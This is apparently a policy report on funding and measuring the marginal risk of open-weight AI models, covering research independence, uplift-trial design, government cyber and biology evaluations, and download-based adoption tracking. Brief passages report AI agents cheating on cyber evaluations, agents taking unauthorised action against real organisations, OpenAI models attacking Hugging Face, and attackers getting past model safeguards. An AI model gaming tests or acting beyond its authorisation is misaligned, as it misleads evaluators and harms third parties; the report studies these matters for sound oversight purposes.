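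A government that wants a particular question answered can also commission a study or carry one out jointly with a company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a joint project between the US centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. The government chose the subject, chemistry, and Scale assembled 600 expert-written questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on them. The models were right about half the time, and usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

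The project gave the centre a test it could hardly have built alone on $10 million a year. But the test scores models' answers and doesn't compare people who have a model with people who don't. Scale also works for the private sector, so a government using its tests should ask which developers are Scale's customers.

Companies can contribute more than the state does. The Treasury's October package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, the credits exceed three years of AISI's planned budget, though they probably cost the companies less than face value to provide. Company and charitable spending on risk research has no reliable total to compare with public spending, because each funder decides for itself what counts.

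### How research loses its independence

Suppose the developer of the model in the worked example pays for three honest studies, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If any of them finds the model safe, the developer publishes that one and withholds the rest. Even though all three studies are honest, a harmful model will now come with a reassuring study 49% of the time. A government that trusts what it reads loses $0.18 billion on average, although a single honest study would have gained it $0.24 billion. If the government had seen all three results and followed the majority, the research would have been worth $0.51 billion.

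Most industry influence on research is less deliberate. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. They also cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that the large majority of computer science academics they studied had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This shows how hard it is to find an expert without ties to industry, though not that the ties changed anybody's results.

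Money and professional habit can also affect which questions researchers ask. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that they emphasized performance far more than user rights and ethical principles. A field with those priorities will produce few experiments on misuse unless somebody pays for them specifically.

Readers can allow for an author's business interests only if they know about them. In 2024 Bommasani and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for research on marginal risk and for a high standard of evidence before governments take drastic action. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai.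 A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. A minister reading the article would want to know which authors stood to lose from regulation. The article may still be right, and Casper and colleagues also have a position to defend, since they want governments to regulate sooner.

Institutes that test closed models have a different problem, because they rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. This problem is much smaller for open models. Beaumont writes that developers keep working with AISI because its tests are rigorous, but a developer that disliked a report could presumably stop. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. So far it has published awkward findings, including dozens of weaknesses it found in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic.

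Staff moves between developers and government institutes create a similar pressure. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An institute could hardly do this work without such people, but those who hope to return to a developer have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

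A government institute can also lose its independence to the government. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the US centre had stopped publishing its research. The chemistry test came out in October through Scale. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the centre would mute its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money, and both could happen.

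The British institute has had a milder dispute with Parliament. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its July request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when the committee's members were away.

### Rules that protect it

The three-study example suggests that the most useful rule is for researchers to register every study before it begins and for the funder to agree in advance to publish all the results by a fixed date. The funder may correct errors and withhold details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to suppress the conclusion. This rule protects an unwelcome result from a minister just as well as from a company.

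Authors should name their employers, shareholdings and directorships in the publication. A general statement that some authors have other affiliations is nearly useless. An institute can bar staff who come from a developer from testing that developer's models for a year or two, and require staff who leave to wait a similar period before joining a developer.

Access to models is harder to protect by contract, because the developer can always decline to sign. A legal right to test models would solve this problem and belongs with the disclosure rules. Until that right exists, an institute can at least pay the ordinary price to use a model instead of accepting credits, and avoid depending on one company for most of its access.

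Establishing an institute by law makes it harder for a new administration to close or redirect it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House of Representatives committee approved a bill that would establish the US centre in law. Unless such a law also requires the centre to publish its findings, the centre could survive and still withhold them.

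### Budgets, politics and pay

The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, while cutting the total for its parent agency, NIST, from $1,847 million to $854 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). About two-thirds of that cut comes from removing funding for local projects that Congress had added to the 2026 budget. But NIST's laboratories, whose expertise the centre draws on, would also lose about 14% of their funding.

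The centre's purpose has changed along with its name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" body. The 2027 request assigns it to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also to speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI and study Chinese models. An office with those instructions will find it easier to report that a Chinese open model adds risk than that an American one does. The British institute also narrowed its remit, and in 2025 it replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

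The US centre has also struggled to keep a director. According to the Associated Press, the government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST to do both jobs.

Pay limits whom an institute can hire. Most offers for technical posts at AISI fall between £65,000 and £145,000. To offer these salaries, it goes outside the normal civil service scale. A 2026 post in AI security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465. A £200,000 grant would cover about four years of that salary, before overheads or computing. In the US, IFP bases its estimate on the top of the general federal pay scale, $195,200, and says senior researchers would need more.

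Salary is only one of the difficulties. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the former AISI adviser Peter Wallich describes security checks that can keep experts new to the UK out of classified discussions, along with rigid promotion rules. He adds that name-blind recruitment, though meant to be fair, can make it harder to spot people with rare skills. AISI has avoided some of these problems by using a quicker approval process for groups of specialist posts.

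### Slow studies and disappearing models

The US centre and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025 and published their first test in October 2026, twenty months later. Open models are only about three months behind closed ones, so a grant-funded study of one named model may well produce its results when hardly anyone still uses that model.

Funders can deal with this by paying for a standing team and a reusable method instead of a single result. IFP thinks a good set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates. That seems optimistic, because models can learn widely distributed tests, which is why Scale keeps its questions private. A government should expect to pay for new questions regularly, and it could set aside some money for studies that have to start within weeks.

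Closed models can also change while a study is under way. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2023, their scores shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions used in the test. Even when the model stays the same, the developer may alter the hidden instructions or filters around it, and outside researchers can't tell whether the model, the instructions or the filters caused a difference in results.

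Changes to closed models make marginal risk harder to measure, because a closed model is often the baseline. If a developer updates its closed service six months into a year-long comparison with a new open model, the two halves of the study have different baselines. Michaelov and colleagues say developers could fix this by letting researchers choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but they know of no developer that does both. Public funders are in a better position than a single university to demand such a promise. Without one, a team can collect all its closed-model results in a short period and record the dates.

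### Should developers pay?

There is a good argument that developers, not taxpayers, should pay for this research, as drug companies pay for their own trials. Developers profit from the products that create the risk, and they have the best engineers, the unreleased models and the records of how people use their closed models.

Most of this is right, but it doesn't mean that developers should run the research. They can supply the money, models and data while somebody else chooses the questions, appoints the researchers and publishes the results. In the example with three studies, the developer's control over publication caused the harm, which would not have occurred if the same developer had paid the same researchers through a body that published everything.

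A pooled fund is the easiest way to pay for independent research, since no single company pays for a study of its own model. IFP supports a bill that would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects at the US centre. IFP wants Congress to keep paying for the core work, which is sensible because a company that gives voluntarily can stop after a result it dislikes, and the fund's managers will know that when they choose what to study.

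A compulsory levy removes that threat. There is a precedent, since drug companies have paid fees towards the US government's review of new medicines since 1992. The law would need to fix the rate for several years and send the money to a body whose board has no industry majority. Otherwise companies could bargain over the research each time they bargained over the fee.

Open models make a levy harder to design. If the levy is a share of sales, hosting companies and developers of closed models will pay nearly all of it, and a developer that gives its weights away will pay little, however much research its model requires. A charge based on the computing power used in training would reach that developer, but not one in China whose weights anyone can download. Universities would also have to pay it unless small projects were exempt. A levy could reasonably pay for most research on closed models,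 but general taxation will have to pay for much of the research on open ones.

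## Testing how much open and closed models add

An uplift study is the most direct way to measure marginal risk. Researchers give a model to some people but not others, then compare how well the two groups do a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it. These studies are slow and expensive, so governments rely mostly on cheaper tests of the models themselves. The two methods have given very different impressions of the same generation of models.

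### Designing an uplift study

A study meant to inform a decision about open weights needs three groups of people, or arms. The search arm has web search alone, the closed arm has web search and a closed model with its usual safeguards, and the open arm has web search and an open model. The difference between the open and search arms is everything the open model adds, and the difference between the open and closed arms is what publishing the weights adds to a service people can already use. A study with two arms can measure only one of these differences.

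Each arm has to match what an attacker would have. People in the closed arm should be allowed to try to bypass the model's refusals, since Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. In the open arm, the researchers should use a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

Keeping AI out of the search arm takes some effort, because search engines now show AI-written answers above the links. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network. Four of the 76 people in their search arm said they had still used AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

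The researchers also have to recruit people whose skills match those of the attacker they are studying. A model may teach beginners what experts already know, or it may help only experts who can spot its mistakes. Hong and colleagues wanted beginners, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Researchers who want separate answers for beginners and experts need a full set of study arms for each group.

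Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a stand-in task. Participants in this trial practised the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless kind of virus used in gene therapy. For cyber attacks, researchers can build a network for people to break into. The stand-in should be difficult at the same steps as the real task, but this is hard to check because hardly anyone has done the real task.

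Participants will know whether they have a model, but the people scoring them should not. In the virus trial, two couriers collected samples under random codes and mixed the arms before the assessors saw them. This blinding mattered because, after the experiment ended, the team lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. Nobody who made that change knew which samples came from which arm, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one.

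Registering the plan in advance also prevents a team from choosing which results to report after seeing them. On one task, keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth, 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues reported both comparisons, but a team with no registered plan could have reported only the second.

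*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Several deal with problems that drug trials don't have, such as a developer updating the model halfway through. The paper also notes that organisations define "uplift" differently. OpenAI, for example, has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. A government commissioning a study should therefore write its own definition into the contract.

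### How many people a study needs

Suppose 10% of people with web search complete a task, and researchers want to know whether a model raises this to 20%. They usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the 5% level), and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

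Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% therefore requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 people per arm.

| Success rate in one arm | Success rate in the other | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
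| 1.4% | 2.0% | 7,300 |
| 1.9% | 2.0% | 300,000 |

The last three rows use the success rates from the fraud example. A study would need about 2,300 people per arm to show that the new open model doubles fraudsters' success compared with web search, 7,300 to show that it beats the safeguarded closed model, and 300,000 to show that it beats the existing open model. Nobody will run a study that large, so uplift studies can detect a large jump in risk but can't be used to enforce a rule about small increments.

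A study that compares all three arms with one another has three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level among the three comparisons raises the number of people needed per arm from 200 to about 260. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5% level for new causal claims. At that level, a single comparison would need about 330 people per arm.

Researchers need fewer participants if they score how far each one gets instead of counting only those who finish. But partial progress may never lead to harm. Someone who completes nine of ten steps towards a weapon doesn't have one, though they may be much closer than someone who gave up at the second.

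### The trials so far

In early 2024, OpenAI and the US research organisation RAND published studies of whether language models could help people prepare biological attacks. Hong and colleagues group both with earlier work that tested planning on paper and looking up information, but not laboratory work.

One trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, working in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 could use the best closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

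That interval is too wide to show that the models were useless. It is consistent with anything from a three-quarters drop in people's success to more than a doubling. The team had expected about 19% of the search arm to finish, but far fewer did. With a true rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per arm, more than four times as many as took part.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with models got at least as far as the others at almost every stage, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis devised afterwards that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

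Models of the same generation helped beginners far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the sample was small, and ten people without a science background did all the written tests, so the results depend a good deal on who those ten were.

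The two trials measured different things, so both results can be right. A beginner can learn from a model which reagent to use, but not how to keep their hands steady or recognize a healthy cell by sight. The laboratory result is a better guide to what beginners could do with 2025 models, though the computer result may be better for judging work done entirely on a computer, such as hacking.

In November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues published *Beyond Automation*, a trial of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 participants by experience into 20 pairs and gave one person in each pair an AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network.

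People with the model found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for people without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model broke into the internal network, as did three of the 20 without it. By a rough calculation that ignores the pairing, the difference is 50 percentage points (95% interval 24 to 76), which is large enough to detect even in a small study. The best individual score still came from someone without the model, so the tool mainly raised the scores of ordinary performers.

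Yu and colleagues also ran the agent with no human help. It scored above the average assisted person but never reached the internal network. In the computer biology trial, too, models working alone often beat the beginners using them. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate what a person could do with it, and it is hard to know which without running a trial with people.

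None of these three trials isolates the effect of publishing a model's weights. The laboratory trial used closed models with their filters off, the computer trial relied mainly on closed models, and the hacking trial used no closed models. Comparing results across the trials wouldn't isolate it either, because the participants and tasks differed. A government that wants to measure this effect will have to fund a trial in which one group uses a closed model with its safeguards on and another uses an open model.

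### Cheaper substitutes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is cheap enough to run on every important model, but it leaves out the user, who has to ask the right question, notice mistakes and carry out the advice.

In OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Zhang adds that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The 1.2-point gap is good evidence that the open model knew nearly as much as the closed one, but it doesn't show that the two would help a person equally. The gap may also be partly due to chance, which commonly moves a score by about three points on a test with, say, 300 questions.

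Another substitute is to use experts, who can take the same test as the model or red-team it, which means questioning it at length and judging whether its help would be useful to an attacker. An expert can notice when a fluent answer omits an essential detail. But experts also know which questions to ask and can fill gaps in an answer without realizing it, so they may overestimate how much the answer would help a beginner.

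In cyber security, testers can let the model attack a simulated network, called a cyber range. This tests whether the model can keep a long attack going, which a set of questions can't. The Last Ones, a range built for UK AISI, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. But the institute acknowledges that the range has no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that sets off many alarms can therefore do well there but might fail against a company that monitors its network.

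### What government tests have found

The US centre, then called CAISI, tested the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It ran the model on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published scores. One test asked models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the open model earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. The margins of error were about one point, so chance doesn't explain the gaps.

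For that comparison, CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that screen requests. This is the right way to compare abilities, but the public doesn't get those versions. If the safeguards halved what an attacker could do with Opus 4.8, its result would be about 19%, slightly below GLM-5.2's. CAISI tested safeguards separately and found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the request looked like ordinary technical work. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

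The British institute tested the same model, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on the range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the range it got only about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute gives the range result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a closed model.

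The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, and NIST published the assessment before the weights came out. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, after the testers had given it access to the network. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in three of ten attempts. These results can't show which model is better, because when two equally good models make ten attempts each and succeed four times in total, more than half the time their success counts will differ by two or more.

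The models differed much more in the exploit tests. The Decoder reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed a full exploit, while the leading US models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. Both findings are from the summer of 2026, and by October GLM-5.2's successor was writing working exploits for Firefox in Anthropic's tests.

In December 2026 the British institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

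The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and it says the results do not reflect performance with them on. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The advice is sensible, even though the test doesn't show that an OpenAI customer could do the same to a real company.

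All three models in the Zero Energy test are closed, so the result is not direct evidence about open ones. If open models keep trailing closed ones by months, one of them may eventually pass the same test. The institute should run each leading open model on Zero Energy as it appears. To make the comparison fair, it should first correct the set-up error and rerun the closed models.

### When the metric changes the answer

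Two tests of the same models can show very different amounts of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compared the same two models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On a set of real software and hardware targets, success rose from 17% to 39% at the "hard" level, and neither model solved any "elite" challenge.

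Part of the explanation may be that the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model with an 80% chance of success at each step completes the attack about 1% of the time, and a model with a 99% chance completes it about 82% of the time. A test that counts only complete attacks shows a sudden leap, while a test that scores each step shows an improvement of about a quarter. Counting complete attacks gives a measure closer to actual harm, but scoring each step gives earlier warning, so a government should ask for both.

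Changing the metric can reverse whether open or closed models look better. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open and seven closed models on a defensive cybersecurity task. Each model read a report about an attack, searched computer logs for traces of it and wrote a rule to detect it in future. The benchmark scored five stages of the task separately.

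At the stage where a model identifies the attacker's techniques, the median open model scored 0.63 and the median closed model 0.43. The benchmark gave credit for correct labels anywhere in the model's output, including its reasoning, and did not penalize wrong ones. When Garg and colleagues instead graded the labels in the rule that the model finally submitted, the open median stayed at 0.63 and the closed median rose to 0.70.

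At the stage where models query the logs, the scoring rule also determined whether open or closed models led. The benchmark passed any model with at least two queries that returned data, and open models led 0.92 to 0.80. When the researchers instead checked whether a model had tested the query it submitted, closed models led 0.96 to 0.84.

These reversals affected two of the five stages, and Garg and colleagues did not build a new overall ranking from their metrics. On the benchmark's own overall score, the best open models matched the best closed ones, but that result depended on another setting, the message limit. By default, the benchmark stops a model after 70 messages and gives it zero for the whole task, even for stages it passed. Raising the limit to 300 increased DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.51 to 0.62, because it had been running out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks.

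The new metrics seem better for this job because a security team uses the submitted rule, not the reasoning behind it. A test of misuse should score whatever an attacker would use. Testers should register that measure in advance, and a government should be suspicious of any open-closed comparison that reports only one metric.

### How the tests go wrong

Testers often fail to get a model's best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that GLM-5.2's developer had recommended. The British institute thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. The two institutes reported on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but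 attackers have unlimited time to get better results from a published open model. One sign of weak elicitation is a score that jumps when a second team tests the same model.

Testing modified versions of open models, as Casper and colleagues recommend, needs the same care. A clumsy modification can damage a model's abilities, and a tester who doesn't check for this may mistake the damage for safety. Running the modified model on ordinary tasks would show whether it still works properly.

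Models can also cheat by getting around the task instead of doing it, which may earn them credit for an ability they lack. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read the records of what the model did, as well as the score.

The tests can cause harm. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Human supervision doesn't reliably prevent this. In the hacking trial, 15 of the 20 people who had a model went outside the permitted targets, compared with two of the 20 who didn't. A range therefore needs to be isolated from the internet, which makes it less realistic.

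Trial results go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, but newer models had come out while it was still running. Participants attended for about 22,000 hours in total, so repeating the trial for every new model is impractical. A government could instead run benchmarks on each release and pay for a new trial when scores have risen substantially since the last one. Each trial would also show how much a given rise in scores helps people, which benchmarks alone can't show.

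Secrecy makes all of these errors harder to catch. CAISI keeps its sensitive biology questions private, since publishing them could help an attacker. Publication can also spoil a test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues had to cut one short because some participants had found the questions online. But outsiders can't repeat a private test, and mistakes are common even in open research. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain significant coding errors. Institutes can get round this problem by sharing their private tests with each other under a confidentiality agreement, and each should run the tests independently before comparing results.

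Even a well-run test measures only part of what determines harm. The laboratory trial supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. A poor score also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better method might have got more out of it. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out through testing that their new models would help someone make a biological weapon, so they all strengthened the models' safeguards, a fallback that open models don't offer.

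Defenders widen the gap further. In the week of the Kimi K3 results, The Decoder reported that OpenAI models had tried to break into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face fought them off with considerable effort and the help of open models. Tests on an undefended range could not have predicted that outcome.

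## Tracking which models are used and how

Tests show what people could do with a model. To judge the actual risk and benefit, a government also has to know how many people use the model and for what. If only closed models have a dangerous ability so far, the government needs to know how soon open models will have it too.

This tracking is usually called "market surveillance", a term that covers both economists' measurement of adoption and competition and the EU's enforcement of product rules. A minister who asks for market surveillance of open models could therefore get download data or compliance documents, depending on who answers.

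### Adoption and competition

NTIA lists how widely a system is adopted as a possible indicator of risk. A fault in a widely used model can affect every product built on it, and NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* discusses the danger of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which a vast range of products depends on one or a few models. Open models can reduce that dependence by giving companies more choice, but a very popular open model could create a monoculture of its own, and adoption figures are needed to tell which is happening.

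The benefits of open weights also depend on adoption. A small company can use them to build a product without training a model or paying a rival for access. But NTIA warns that open weights can create the appearance of competition while a few companies control most of the computing power and skilled staff. Analysts also use adoption figures to decide which tools belong in the baseline, and as the denominator when they estimate risk from incident reports.

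A competition authority can get data that researchers can't. In a formal market study, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order companies to hand over sales figures, contracts and internal documents, and fine those that refuse. The CMA's 2023 review of foundation models was not a formal market study, so it did not use those powers. British law also restricts what the CMA may publish or pass on, which limits how much AISI could learn from it. And the CMA would struggle to enforce an order against a Chinese developer with no British office.

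Sales figures alone would understate the use of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue. By that estimate, open models have 20% of use but only 5% of revenue, so an authority that tracked only revenue would understate their share of use by a factor of four. The paper calls for continuous monitoring of open models, similar to what competition authorities do in other industries.

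### Product surveillance in the EU

The EU's market surveillance authorities are national bodies that enforce product rules, and the AI Act of 2024 extended their work to AI systems. Each member state must name at least one. Spain created a new agency, but authorities that already supervise medical devices or banks generally keep that job when AI is involved. Market surveillance authorities can demand documents, training data and, in some cases, source code. They can also order a company to correct or withdraw a product.

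Post-market monitoring is the provider's own duty. The provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must have a plan for collecting data on the system's performance throughout its life, use the data to check that the system still complies with the law, and report serious incidents. Monitoring a hospital product built on an open model could produce good evidence of how well the product works, but it would not show how many other people use the same model.

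As of December 2026, this duty has no practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Most of its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, have applied since August 2026.

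The Act's rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, were not postponed. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, but have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is much less effective for an open model because copies stay in circulation. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

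The developer of an open model does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model gets no exemption for the product.

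The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for the open model Kimi K2.5 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, so both fall below the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores higher on Epoch AI's general index of ability (148) than the older closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142), which exceeds the threshold at an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

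The Commission can also designate a model based on other characteristics, including its reach. The law presumes high impact when a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But people who download an open model don't have to register as business users, so the Commission would need another way to measure its reach.

### Downloads

The most common measure is downloads from Hugging Face, which counts requests for a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there. By March 2026, its regional totals added up to 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The report also gives an overall figure of more than 3 billion for the tracked models but doesn't explain the difference.

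Many of these downloads are automatic. vLLM, a program for running models, downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M in its routine software tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. If Hugging Face showed 10 million downloads of a model, and between 60% and 95% of them were automated or repeated, that would leave between 0.5 million and 4 million deployments, an eightfold range.

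Download counts can also rank models in the wrong order. If 95% of the first model's 10 million downloads are automated, and 60% of a second model's 5 million are, the first has 0.5 million deployments and the second has 2 million. Lambert and Brand argue that comparisons between models largely hold despite the noise. That seems reasonable for models of similar size, but less so for models of different sizes, because they also say that automated downloads inflate the figures for small models most.

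Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, or use a copy that its cloud provider already stores. Even 0.5 million deployments could therefore mean far more than 0.5 million users.

Hugging Face's internal download records are better than its public ones. Longpre and colleagues used them to count at most one download per user per day, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. For some analyses they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old test software accounts for many of those downloads. The public records cover only the past 30 days and don't remove repeat downloads in the same way. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, and a government can't count on having the same access to its internal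 records.

The choice of which models to count matters as much as the cleaning. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. Lambert and Brand put China's share at 56% for March 2026. The later date explains part of the difference, but Lambert and Brand also count only prominent language models, while Longpre and colleagues include image models and the many versions uploaded by hobbyists and online communities.

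Most downloads are of small models, so they provide little evidence about the most dangerous abilities. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), while the mean was about 20 billion. A government concerned about serious misuse should track the few most capable models separately, because a rise in total downloads may come entirely from small ones.

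### Derivatives, hosting and surveys

A derivative is a model made by modifying another. Lambert and Brand count derivatives using a label on Hugging Face that names the parent model. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. This is some evidence of the monoculture NTIA warned about, at least among people who modify models.

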